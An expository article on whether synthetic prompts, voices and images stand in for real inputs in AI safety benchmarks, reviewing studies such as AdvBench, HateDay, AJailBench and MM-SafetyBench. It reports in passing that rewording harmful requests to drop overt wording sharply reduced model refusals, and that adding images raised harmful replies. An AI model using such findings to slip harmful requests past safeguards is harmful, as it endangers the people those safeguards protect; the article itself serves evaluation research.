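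A model asked to write questions for a safety test may also refuse, which is not a problem for mathematics tests. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) describes a dataset of toxic sentences paired with polite versions written by language models. Because many refusals could end up among the outputs, a separate classifier was trained to find and remove them. This filtering cleans the data but does not replace the items the models refused to write.

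Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 500 mild requests and 500 severe ones, and the model refuses to write 400 of the severe ones. Severe requests now make up 100 of 600 items, or 17% of the set instead of 50%. Reweighting can restore the intended proportions, but the resulting failure rate is reliable only if the remaining 100 are typical of severe requests. They probably aren't, because the model will have refused to write the worst ones, so the failure rate may be too low.

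### Do harmful-request benchmarks resemble real requests?

Researchers can avoid the refusals by using a model without safety training. In 2023, an "uncensored" open model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, generated the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets of harmful requests. Researchers often use AdvBench alongside HarmBench, a set of requests written by people.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words, word pairs and triplets in the two prompt sets and found many that signal harm. Some, such as "steal", sound bad in any context. Others, such as "without getting caught", consist of harmless words that together make criminal intent obvious. The researchers argue that even unskilled criminals rarely incriminate themselves so plainly, and that the prompts seem designed to trigger a model's safety training. When they reworded requests to remove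 such language, they found that models' refusals had depended heavily on it.

They also found that AdvBench is repetitive. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, over 45% of its prompts had a near-copy in the set at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of its prompts were unique, compared with 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, but the mathematics problems had only 3.5%.

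*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found less duplication when it assembled a new test from several older ones and removed near-copies, also at a similarity threshold of 0.85. AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 360, while all 200 HarmBench prompts survived. The two results probably differ because similarity scores depend on the software that produces them, and because removing duplicates leaves one prompt from each group of copies. Either way, AdvBench contains much less information than 520 distinct prompts would. A model that refuses one request for help with identity theft will probably refuse the next four, so an evaluator who counts five successes will be too confident in the result.

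Golchin and Wetter's broader conclusion warrants some caution. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data services to AI developers and so benefits if the free datasets look inadequate. Rewording a request may also make it less harmful, so a model that answers the new version has not necessarily missed a harmful purpose. And model authorship cannot be the whole cause of the overt wording, because the hand-written HarmBench shares it. Researchers tend to use explicit words when they want a request to be so clearly harmful that nobody can dispute the right reply.

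Golchin and Wetter also do not compare the benchmarks with a sample of real harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) comes closer, comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both does not guarantee that an evaluation covers what users ask.

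*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* acknowledges a limit to this comparison. Most real queries are about homework, code or recipes, so any set of harmful requests will differ from them. The benchmarks could therefore be far from ordinary use and still close to what attackers type. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper identifies none. Until one exists, the claim that real attackers' requests are subtler than those in the benchmarks is plausible but unmeasured, though some people surely do type blunt requests into chatbots out of curiosity or carelessness.

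Comparing human-written text with a model's rewrite of it can show the effect of wording alone, because the content stays the same. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studies how models respond when a user gives them offensive text and asks them to do something innocuous with it. To check the effect of using mostly synthetic material, the study had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan while keeping their meaning. An automatic moderation tool still classed 184 of the rewrites as harmful. Across those 184 pairs, the tested models' behaviour did not differ significantly between the original posts and the rewrites.

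This is one of the few direct comparisons of real and synthetic text in a safety test, and the result is encouraging. But with only 184 pairs, the test could easily miss a difference of several percentage points, and the moderation tool had already removed the rewrites that strayed furthest from the originals. More importantly, each rewrite takes its subject, target and degree of malice from a real post. A generator that starts from the name of a risk category has to invent all three, and this comparison doesn't test how well it does so.

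### Generated dialect

The failure rates for Claude 3 Haiku that Yu and colleagues reweighted come from AIR-Bench 2024, which contains 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. GPT-4o rewrote some of the prompts in less common dialects so that they would reflect more than one way of speaking, and experts then reviewed the results.

*On Air-Bench 2024*, a critical essay, estimates from a quick sample that this step produced about a third of the prompts, or roughly 1,900. Its examples read like caricatures. Many open with a greeting such as "Oi mate" and mark each dropped letter with an apostrophe. One request for help stealing a company's passwords ends, for no apparent reason, with "Sydney's where it's at!" People who write in their own dialect seldom use these apostrophes, which imply that it is a defective form of standard English, and the Scottish Book Trust advises writers of Scots to leave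 them out. The reviewers had backgrounds in AI safety and policy, which did not qualify them to judge Jamaican or Glaswegian speech.

The essay also considers a defence of AIR-Bench, which claims only that its prompts simulate how speakers of other dialects might phrase a request. On that reading, the prompts test whether a model stays cautious when a request is worded strangely, and the wording need not match how any real community speaks. This is reasonable, but a company could not then use the score to show that its assistant treats Scottish and American users equally well.

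The dialect's effect on refusals is unknown. The essay proposes comparing each dialect prompt with the plain prompt it came from. If models refuse both equally often, the rewriting adds little beyond extra items. If they refuse the dialect prompts less often, the benchmark has exposed a weakness, though someone would still need to collect prompts from real speakers to learn whether the weakness affects them.

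### Hate-speech detectors on a day of real posts

The most thorough comparison with natural inputs concerns hate speech detectors, which are safety tools themselves. Researchers often test them with HateCheck, a suite of short sentences that each test a known difficulty, such as negation or a misspelt slur. Many of the sentences were made by inserting the names of different groups into templates. Researchers also commonly test detectors on academic datasets, which consist mostly of real posts selected and labelled by researchers.

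For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labeled each tweet. The researchers then ran publicly available hate speech detectors on these tweets, on HateCheck and on academic datasets. Average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector ranks hateful posts above others, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

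The fall is large, but part of it occurs because only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and average precision drops when the target is rare. For example, if a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, 98% of the posts it flags will be hateful in a test set that is half hateful. With the same error rates, the figure drops to 22% among tweets of which 0.7% are hateful. A detector that ranked the tweets at random would have an average precision of about 0.7%, so 9.4% is poor but well above chance.

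Rarity does not explain everything, because the random tweets also contained content that the tests under-represent. Insults and swearing that target no protected group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hate speech, depending on the language, and detectors confused the two. Of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful, on average 32% were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted hate speech to condemn it, or were replies that made no sense without the rest of the conversation.

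The targets of the hate speech also differed. Political hatred, which made up 66% of the hate speech in German, was more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. The amount of labelled data had no significant link with detectors' performance, but detectors did better where the datasets' targets were closer to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. Some of that correlation may be accidental. India, for example, had a closer match than the United States and the best detection, but it also had the most hate speech, which raises average precision by itself.

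The real sample also has weaknesses. It comes from one platform on one day, and hate speech is so rare that 20,000 tweets from Kenya contained only 31 hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues accept that their figures are less certain than those from the larger, richer test sets.

HateCheck's 87.2% is still useful to a developer checking whether a detector handles negation, but it would badly mislead a platform planning its moderation. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that human moderators using the best public detectors would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate speech. For English alone, that meant 5.1 million tweets a day. The academic datasets would also have misled the platform, even though real people wrote most of their posts, because researchers had not chosen those posts to represent what a moderator sees.

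## Do synthetic voices stand in for recorded speakers?

Most spoken safety tests begin as text, so they have the same problems as written prompts. The synthesiser that reads the prompts aloud can add others.

### How spoken safety tests are made

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes AJailBench, a test set built from 1,495 written requests for content that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. A Google Cloud synthesiser read the requests aloud in 118 timbres (voice qualities) and four English accents: British, American, Australian and Indian. This variety keeps the results from depending on a single voice, but it does not make the synthesiser read text as a person would. For instance, it spelled out jumbled strings of letters.

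Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, argue that reading text prompts aloud hardly tests the risks specific to audio, such as those that depend on the speaker or background sounds. Their benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, has more than 10,000 clips with over 50 speakers in 17 languages. They gathered the content rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord, and had language models write lines that someone might say on them. A synthesiser then read the lines in voices chosen for age or identity, some of them cloned from a sample recording of a particular person. For the other languages, Google Translate translated the lines and the synthesiser reread them in the same voice. Some clips also contain sound effects from public libraries.

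Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe clip only if it sounded natural and intelligible, a transcript filter missed it, and a human reviewer agreed that it broke the rules. Requiring intelligible speech helps ensure that each clip matches its label, but it also excludes the mumbled and half-audible requests that a voice assistant will receive in use.

### What synthetic speech leaves out

A person asking the hay fever question aloud might sneeze, say "two, no, three tablets" and turn away from the phone halfway through. A synthesiser given the written question will normally produce one fluent sentence that sounds as if it were spoken at a constant distance from the microphone.

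A range of synthetic accents and timbres covers little of what real recordings contain. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) lists many of the missing behaviours. People say "um" and "you know", repeat words, abandon sentences and start again, correct themselves, interrupt, give long numbers in pieces and sound annoyed or pleased. Real recordings also contain echoes, traffic, the effects of cheap microphones and other people talking. Age or illness can make a speaker hoarse, breathy or slow.

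Synthetic speech can sound natural to listeners even when it lacks hesitation and emotion. Lee and colleagues asked three annotators to rate recorded dialogues, synthetic readings of the same transcripts, and synthetic dialogues with hesitations and emotion added. All three kinds scored between 3.88 and 3.99 out of 5 for voice naturalness, but the added behaviours raised the scores for convincing hesitation from 2.97 to 3.76 and for emotion from 3.59 to 4.33. A filter that keeps only natural-sounding clips, like the one for AudioSafetyBench, would therefore let through speech that lacks both.

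High ratings can also mislead in the other direction. In a separate test, ten people rated whole conversations. A simulated user that Lee and colleagues built scored 4.06 on average, while recordings of real people pursuing the same goals scored 3.67. The simulated user can't have been more realistic than the real people, but it may have been more pleasant to listen to.

### Safety scores for spoken dialogues

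*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) provides direct evidence about safety. It studied audio-language models, which accept sound as well as text, as judges that score a conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). To make test material, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time in 100 harmless dialogues so that the turn became unsafe. A synthesiser spoke each new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues across eight kinds of harm and five levels of severity.

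To check whether the synthesiser itself affected the scores, Ivry and Watanabe also resynthesised turns from the harmless dialogues without changing the words. They replaced one turn at a time, and three judges scored the altered dialogues both from audio alone and with a transcript. The safety score rose in all six cases, by between 0.014 and 0.031. Audio Flamingo 3's average from audio alone, for instance, rose from 0.739 for the originals to 0.770 for the altered versions. Recognition errors barely changed, so the cause was probably something in the sound or delivery.

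A shift of 0.03 would change the verdict only on dialogues close to the line between safe and unsafe. But the shift was always in the same direction, so testing more clips would not average it out. The experiment replaced only one turn in dialogues of three to ten turns, and replacing every turn might have a larger effect.

The "original" audio was also synthetic, which weakens the result. The dialogues came from DeepDialogue, whose text was written by language models and voiced by synthesisers, so Ivry and Watanabe compared two synthetic versions of the same words. Their experiment shows that changing the synthesis can change a safety score, but it cannot show how far either version is from recorded speech. It also used only harmless dialogues and tested judges rather than assistants that have to decide whether to help.

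To test refusals directly, researchers would record people reading the same harmful requests as a synthesiser, then give both versions to an assistant. Ivry and Watanabe did not do this, and neither Song and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues describe matching human recordings of their spoken requests. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether an assistant refuses a synthetic voice more or less often than a real one.

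### Children's speech

Researchers have made stronger comparisons in speech recognition by testing the same systems on recorded and synthetic speech. These comparisons measure whether a system gets the words right, usually by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Getting the words right is only one of the things that determine whether a system behaves safely.

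*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a synthesiser to produce childlike speech from the transcripts of real English recordings of children. Whisper Large V3, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic versions and 21.7% on the recordings. The words were identical, so the difference is entirely style shift. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children. The paper reports this comparison for only one recogniser.

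The recordings were clear enough for people to understand. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the wider benchmark, WildASR, which also includes older speakers, strong accents and bad acoustics.

Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, found a smaller gap between synthetic and recorded speech using voices cloned from real children. They cloned each voice from a single clip of about four seconds. A small version of Whisper made errors on 7.7% of words in the synthetic test and 19.8% in recordings of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures. Before synthesis, the researchers deleted words such as "um" from the transcripts and left out long utterances, which made the synthetic test tidier than the recordings.

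Their main purpose was to find out whether cloned speech could help train a recogniser. The table shows the word error rates of the same recogniser after different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Synthetic test | Real children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 19.8% |
| Recordings of children telling stories | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Clones of those children | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Clones of children from another collection | 5.7% | 26.5% |

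A developer relying on the synthetic test would choose the recogniser trained on clones of the storytelling children, which makes nearly twice as many errors with real children as the one trained on recordings. In the last row, training on clones from the other collection, which consists of science lessons, seemed to improve the recogniser on the synthetic test but made it worse on real speech.

The first set of clones came from the same synthesiser and the same collection of stories as the test. This overlap resembles the advantage language models have on questions they wrote themselves. It matters for safety tests because developers also train voice assistants on synthetic speech. If the training and the test use the same synthesiser, a good score may show only that the assistant has adapted to that synthesiser.

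### Twins of Turkish recordings

The studies of children show that a gap exists but not which missing features cause it. Tuncer and colleagues looked for the causes by making synthetic twins more realistic one step at a time. For the set produced at each step, they also calculated how many random real recordings would estimate the real error rate equally well.

The researchers started with 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud on their own devices. For each recording, a synthesiser called XTTS read the same sentence in one of its stock voices. The researchers next matched the pitch of the real speaker, then cloned the speaker from a different recording. Because the collection did not identify its speakers, they used software to find the recording with the most similar voice.

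A further step imitated the recording channel. It gave the synthetic speech the tonal balance, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression of the real recording. Six recognisers then transcribed every version:

| XTTS version | Error rate compared with real speech | Correlation in sentence difficulty (ρ) | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | −5.7 points | 0.38 | 9 |
| Stock voice of similar pitch | −7.9 points | 0.38 | 5 |
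| Stock voice with channel | −1.8 points | 0.35 | 45 |
| Clone | +0.5 points | 0.44 | 32 |
| Clone with channel | +5.2 points | 0.44 | 19 |
| Clone with channel and speaking rate | +13.5 points | 0.41 | 3 |

The stock voices were too easy to understand. Adding the channel raised the worth from 9 to 45 and removed most of the error in the overall rate, so the recognisers made about the right number of mistakes. It did not improve the correlation in difficulty, and the mistakes were still not on the right sentences.

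For individual recognisers, the clone's error averaged 3.6 points in one direction or the other. These errors largely cancelled out, leaving an average error of 0.5 points across recognisers. Despite this small average, the set was only as informative as 32 recordings.

Adding the channel to the clone made it too hard. A clone already picks up some of the noise and tone of the sample it imitates, so the extra step probably degraded the speech a second time. Matching the speaking rate made things much worse, perhaps because XTTS distorts speech when it changes speed.

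Tuncer and colleagues repeated the main steps with two other synthesisers. The table gives the worth as measured with six recognisers, followed in brackets by the worth with 19:

| Synthesiser | Stock voice | Clone | Clone with channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS | 9 (10) | 32 (60) | 19 (22) |
| Chatterbox | 56 (66) | 21 (23) | 122 (70) |
| VoxCPM2 | 2 (2) | 3 (4) | 7 (8) |

The best twin, a Chatterbox clone with the channel added, was worth 122 recordings with six recognisers and 70 with 19. Tuncer and colleagues compare it with a stock voice worth about 9, but that voice came from XTTS. Chatterbox's stock voice was worth 56 recordings with six recognisers and 66 with 19. With 19 recognisers, cloning the speakers and copying the channel therefore added the equivalent of only four recordings, and most of the improvement came from choosing a better synthesiser. The estimate of 122 is also very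 uncertain, with a 95% interval from 49 to 239.

Cloning made a clearer difference on VoxForge, a second Turkish collection whose recording sessions identify the speakers. There the Chatterbox stock voice was worth 8 recordings, the clone 52, and the clone with channel 54. The stock voice and the clone used the same synthesiser, and their intervals (3 to 18 and 30 to 76) do not overlap.

The voice-comparison software rated VoxCPM2's clones as the most similar to the real speakers. They were also the best guide to which sentences were hard, with a correlation of 0.62. But the recognisers' error rates were 10.2 points lower on these clones than on the real recordings, so the whole set was worth only 3 recordings. An evaluator could use the clones to look for difficult sentences but not to estimate how often a recogniser fails.

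Adding ordinary background noise or echo had the opposite effect. With a fourth synthesiser, Piper, it raised the worth from 4 to between 31 and 39 but lowered the correlation in difficulty from 0.48 to about 0.40. The noise made the number of errors realistic, but it added them in the wrong places.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from randomness in the synthesiser. When Tuncer and colleagues cloned the same recordings twice, sentence difficulty in the two synthetic versions correlated at only 0.69, so a clone could hardly be expected to correlate more strongly with a real recording. The rest of the disagreement was spread over many sentences and had almost no relation to background noise, pauses or speaking rate. It may come from small differences in how a person says a particular sentence.

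Even with Chatterbox's stock voice, the six recognisers ranked in exactly the right order on the Common Voice sentences. This was a fairly easy test, because the six included both the smallest version of Whisper and one of the largest, which are easy to tell apart. With all 19 recognisers, Kendall's τ was 0.90 for Chatterbox's stock voice and 0.95 for its clones, compared with 0.80 and 0.91 for XTTS. The synthetic speech was thus good enough for rough comparisons even when it was not good enough to estimate an error rate.

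### Reading aloud and talking

The Turkish volunteers read sentences from a screen, so their recordings are not natural inputs in the strict sense. People who talk to an assistant usually make up their sentences as they go. Tay and colleagues found that seven recognisers had an average error rate in English of 4.1% on read sentences and 19.9% on recorded conversation. A synthetic twin that perfectly imitated a volunteer's reading could therefore still be a poor substitute for spontaneous speech.

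The difference also matters when evaluators try to make synthetic speech more realistic after generating it. Tay and colleagues used software to add echoes, telephone-line effects and other disturbances to real recordings, and the same can be done to synthetic ones. When they inserted short stretches of noise between fragments of speech, the English error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.7% for read sentences but from 19.9% to 87.6% for conversation. Such averages can be inflated by recognisers that output whole phrases nobody said, because every added word counts as an error. Still, an evaluator who tested the noise only on fluent synthetic speech could conclude that it had little effect.

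People also say different things when they speak than when they write. Many spoken turns are only a word or two, such as "stop" or "next". The seven recognisers had error rates between 38.7% and 73.9% on English utterances of fewer than six words. A set of written prompts read aloud will contain few turns like these, so it differs from real speech in its mix of utterances as well as in the style of the voice.

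### When a voice agent has to act

Recognition errors matter more when a system acts on spoken requests. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMind*, built a voice agent that chooses software tools and fills in their settings. They tested it on 150 requests, each in both a human recording and a synthetic version. The agent chose the right tool for 93.3% of the synthetic requests and 86.0% of the recorded ones, and filled in the settings correctly for 67.3% and 60.7% respectively.

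This is one of the few paired tests of a voice agent, but it does not isolate the effect of a real voice. The researchers deliberately included stuttering, hesitation or background noise in 60 of the 150 recordings, 20 of each. The difference in tool choice amounts to 11 requests, all of which could have come from those 60 recordings. If so, the agent did equally well with synthetic voices and ordinary recorded ones. Separate results for the 90 ordinary recordings would settle the question, but Liang and colleagues do not report them.

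The agent may also have had an advantage on the synthetic requests, because it was trained largely on speech from CosyVoice2 and the test used a synthesiser from the same family. As with the children's recogniser, this familiarity could explain part of the gap.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of hesitation and emotion without real voices. Two simulated users gave details such as dates and names to an agent that first transcribed their speech. With a plain simulated user, the agent's score for recording those details was 3.7 points lower from speech than from the written text. With a user that hesitated, corrected itself and expressed emotion, the gap was 24.3 points. The two users also said different things, so manner of speaking alone cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a test with only fluent voices can make an agent look much more reliable than it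 is.

Accents are harder to judge because the available comparison doesn't use the same words for synthetic and real voices. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026), Whisper had an error rate of 17.1% on questions read by a synthetic Nigerian voice. On 500 real recordings of Nigerian speakers, the rate was 28.9%. The recordings contained general speech, and the choice of text can matter a lot. The same synthetic voice produced error rates of 7.9%, 14.5% and 17.1% on three sets of questions. The comparison therefore suggests that synthetic accents may be too easy to transcribe, but it cannot show by how much.

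In one question from Bao's study, Whisper turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay", and three of the four systems that looked up the answer failed completely. On that set of questions, mistranscribed names were involved in 87 to 96% of the cases where a system answered the written question correctly but the spoken one wrongly. Drug names in a medical safety test would be similarly vulnerable.

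### From recognition errors to safety failures

Synthetic speech can be easier or harder to recognise than real speech. It tends to be easier when it is fluent and clean, as with the cloned children and the XTTS stock voices. It can be harder when the synthesiser pronounces words oddly or when an evaluator adds too much noise. On VoxForge, for example, the recognisers' error rate was 4.5 points higher on Chatterbox's stock voice than on the real recordings. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the gap by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

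Speech recognition errors can cause safety failures or prevent them, so testing with clear synthetic voices can make an assistant look either safer or less safe than it is with real callers. Suppose a caller says they have taken fifteen tablets and the recogniser transcribes this as "five". The assistant may not tell them to get emergency help, although it would have done so with the right number. A clear synthetic voice would hide this failure. Now suppose another caller asks for help with stalking somebody, and the assistant would comply if it understood. If traffic noise makes the request unintelligible, the assistant will probably ask the caller to repeat it, and the grader will record no failure. A clear synthetic voice would then make the assistant look less safe than it is with callers on a busy street.

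The size of a recognition gap also poorly predicts the size of a safety gap. Ivry and Watanabe gave a text-only judge based on Meta's Llama model either accurate transcripts of the dialogues or transcripts from Whisper. At the severity level where an unsafe turn lowered the safety score least, the drop was 0.457 with accurate transcripts and 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper's large version, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. A smaller version of Whisper made more than twice as many errors, but the drop was almost the same, at 0.288. The safety gap probably depends on whether the errors fall on the few words that make a sentence dangerous.

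If an assistant converts speech to text before replying, an evaluator can compare the transcripts of the recorded and synthetic versions of a request. If they match, the voice can't have affected the reply. This check does not work for models that process sound directly. Ivry and Watanabe reversed their audio in 160-millisecond slices, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness. Differences in delivery still affected how sharply one judge, MERaLiON, separated unsafe dialogues from safe ones, while Audio Flamingo 3 hardly changed on that measure. An assistant built on such a model could respond differently to a frightened caller and a calm synthetic voice even if it recognised every word.

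## Do generated images stand in for photographs?

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so a user can send a photograph of some hay fever tablets and ask how many to take. Researchers have tested the safety of these models on both real and generated pictures, though they have rarely done the same with voices. But they have seldom matched the real and generated pictures by subject, so most comparisons cannot separate the effect of what the pictures show from the effect of how they were made.

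### What the test pictures look like

Many safety tests use scenes that an image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes from a written description. Others use typographic images, which show a harmful phrase as text, and pair them with a written message asking the model to act on the phrase. Researchers also retrieve photographs from large web collections, and some use memes that people made to share. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, sorted twelve earlier test sets by image source. Four contained only real-world images, two only synthetic ones and six a mixture.

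Generated images are more often hard to make out than images from the web. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen et al., 2024) used the same 158 search terms to collect images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. The researchers could not classify 29% of the generated images as safe or unsafe, compared with 13% of those from the web. Typical reasons were blur and unreadable text.

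Image generators can also block a request. Stable Diffusion's filter checks for 20 sensitive concepts, such as nudity. If test makers leave the filter on, their set will lack the most explicit pictures, much as a language model's refusals remove the most severe prompts.

Synthetic scenes can also put objects in unusual places or at unusual sizes. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes Common-O, a perception test from outside safety that asks models which objects appear in both of two pictures. The researchers photographed real objects for 45% of the main test and rendered the rest with a video-game engine, placing objects at random and scaling them to fit a maximum size. The best model answered 35% of this mixed test correctly, but only about 1% of a second test made entirely of rendered scenes. The scenes in the second test also contained more objects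 (8 to 16 instead of 3 to 7), so the lower score does not show that rendered scenes are harder.

### Memes and generated scenes

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, compared several kinds of picture directly. They gathered memes from public research collections and had GPT-4o write harmful requests to go with each one, for instance for a fake news story or a scam email. They then sent 514 of these requests to five open models, changing only the accompanying picture. In a second version of the test, the model had to describe the picture before it received the request. The table shows the average share of harmful replies, as judged by an automatic moderation model:

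| Picture | Request sent with picture | Request sent after description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | – |
| Text as an image | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Generated scene | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Generated scene with text | 54.2% | 46.5% |
| Meme | 59.0% | 47.0% |

Sending any picture together with the request raised the rate of harmful replies by at least 17 points. The choice of picture changed the rate by up to 11 points, and memes produced the highest rate. Lee and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial images may underestimate how vulnerable models are in real use.

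However, the comparison gave the memes an advantage. GPT-4o wrote each request to fit its meme, while the researchers picked the other pictures at random from an older test set, MM-SafetyBench. Those pictures might match the general category of a request but not its details. For example, a request for a scam email about a parcel could come with a picture of an unrelated fraud. The memes may have been more effective because they fitted the requests better. Shuffling the memes among the requests would test this explanation.

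Text in the image may also matter, since memes usually carry a caption. When the models described the image first, they gave harmful replies at rates between 45% and 47% for all three kinds of image with text, compared with 40% for generated scenes without text. The rate for generated scenes with text was within half a percentage point of the rate for memes.

The gap also varied between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful replies to 59.5% of requests with a generated scene and 60.1% with a meme, but for InternVL2.5-8B the figures were 32.1% and 45.1%. Even so, the five models ranked in nearly the same order with both kinds of picture. Only two pairs swapped places, and the models in each pair were within about 3 points of each other.

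The memes in this test were real, but nobody had sent them to a chatbot to get help with a scam. The results therefore show how models respond to a real picture combined with a synthetic request.

### Photographs from the web

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap in the opposite direction. Its test set, MIS, pairs a neutral question with two pictures that together imply something harmful. For instance, a picture of a camera and one of a bedroom can suggest secret filming. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the pictures for 1,675 "easy" items, which show something visibly unsafe, and 510 "hard" items, which don't. For another 100 items, the researchers retrieved photographs from the web.

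Across 14 models, the average failure rate was 78% on the easy generated items, 80% on the hard ones and 70% on the items with photographs. Every model failed less often with photographs than on the easy items. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models were tested on the same 100 photographic items. If those items happened to be less demanding, every model would have failed less often on them.

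Ding and colleagues suggest that photographs may be closer to the images the models were trained on. They also note that the retrieved photographs were simpler and showed only the objects the question needed. That simplicity comes from how the researchers searched, and a generator could produce equally plain pictures. The paper does not show that the 100 questions matched those in the generated sets, so the subjects of the questions may have differed too.

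The models ranked similarly on the two kinds of picture, with a Kendall's τ of 0.77 between the easy items and the photographic ones. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi-3.5-Vision, failed far less often than the others, and without them τ falls to 0.65. As with the machine translation systems, part of the agreement came from large differences between systems.

Starting from photographs can also change which dangers a test covers. Qu, Li and colleagues gave a language model 10,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and asked it to find a hidden hazard in each. The model then wrote an otherwise harmless remark that would be dangerous in that setting, such as one about heating something in a bookshop. After adding similar photographs from the web, the researchers had 35,610 items covering 39 kinds of situation.

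This method can find hazards that nobody put on a list, but it also has gaps. The picture and the text each had to be harmless alone, which ruled out subjects such as drugs and gambling. Drug offences make up 13.5% of MIS. Comparing failure rates on the two sets would therefore mean comparing different dangers as well as different kinds of picture. Qu, Li and colleagues could have kept the dangers the same by making generated versions of their photographs, but they did not.

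### A newer image generator

Image generators have improved quickly, so a test's results may depend on when it was built. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt part of MM-SafetyBench, whose original scenes came from Stable Diffusion. The paper kept the harmful questions from six categories and made new pictures with a more recent generator, Qwen-Image. The failure rate rose from 22.7% to 41.0%, which the paper attributes to the better pictures.

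Zhang and colleagues changed the generator and also expanded the short phrases used to produce the pictures into detailed descriptions of actions, surroundings and objects. Automatic scores for how well the pictures matched the text rose as well, one of them from 0.52 to 0.67. The new pictures may therefore have caused more failures because they showed the harmful activity more fully. Giving the same descriptions to both generators would separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the generator.

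The scoring is also unclear. The paper does not name the model behind the two failure rates, but 22.7% is its figure for Qwen2.5-VL on the original set. On the new set, Qwen2.5-VL refused about 21% of the harmful requests, averaged over the six categories. If every other reply counted as a failure, the rate would be 79%, not 41%. The 41% must come from a different model or a different scoring rule, so the true effect of the new pictures could be larger or smaller than 18 points.

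Both sets of images are synthetic, so a higher failure rate is not evidence that the new test is more realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their images may lack the subtle, noisy or culturally specific details of real ones. Still, the result is a reason not to compare failure rates across tests built with different generators. A company that replaced its test images between testing two versions of an assistant could mistake the effect of the new images for a decline in safety.

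### Filters for unsafe images

Many websites use image classifiers to detect nudity, violence and other unsafe content. After discarding unclear pictures, Qu, Shen and colleagues tested eight classifiers on 5,060 real and 5,086 generated images. The table shows results on sexual content for three classifiers whose training images are known. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe images and raises few false alarms.

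| Classifier | Training images | F1 on real images | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Each of these classifiers generally did better on the kind of image it was trained on, but not in every category. Q16, which was trained on real images, scored 0.693 on real violent images and 0.612 on generated ones. On shocking images, however, it scored 0.630 on real ones and 0.836 on generated ones.

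Differences between the collections may explain some of this. The same search term can bring up a news photograph on the web and a fantasy painting on Lexica. Unsafe images also made up 36% of the real set and 44% of the generated one, and F1 tends to rise when unsafe images are more common.

The researchers looked for causes in the generated images that classifiers got wrong. Many were in an artistic style or were grids of several small pictures. The researchers then took realistic unsafe images that the classifiers had recognised and made them look increasingly like oil paintings, or arranged them in grids of 4, 9 or 16 parts. After removing examples whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the painting effect became stronger or the grid larger. The classifiers had recognised all the originals, so accuracy could not have risen, but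 the gradual decline suggests that style and layout do affect them.

The painted style is an artifact only if the classifier is meant to screen photographs. People made the Lexica pictures for their own purposes, so the pictures are natural inputs for a classifier that screens the output of an image generator. Testing that classifier on web photographs could be misleading.

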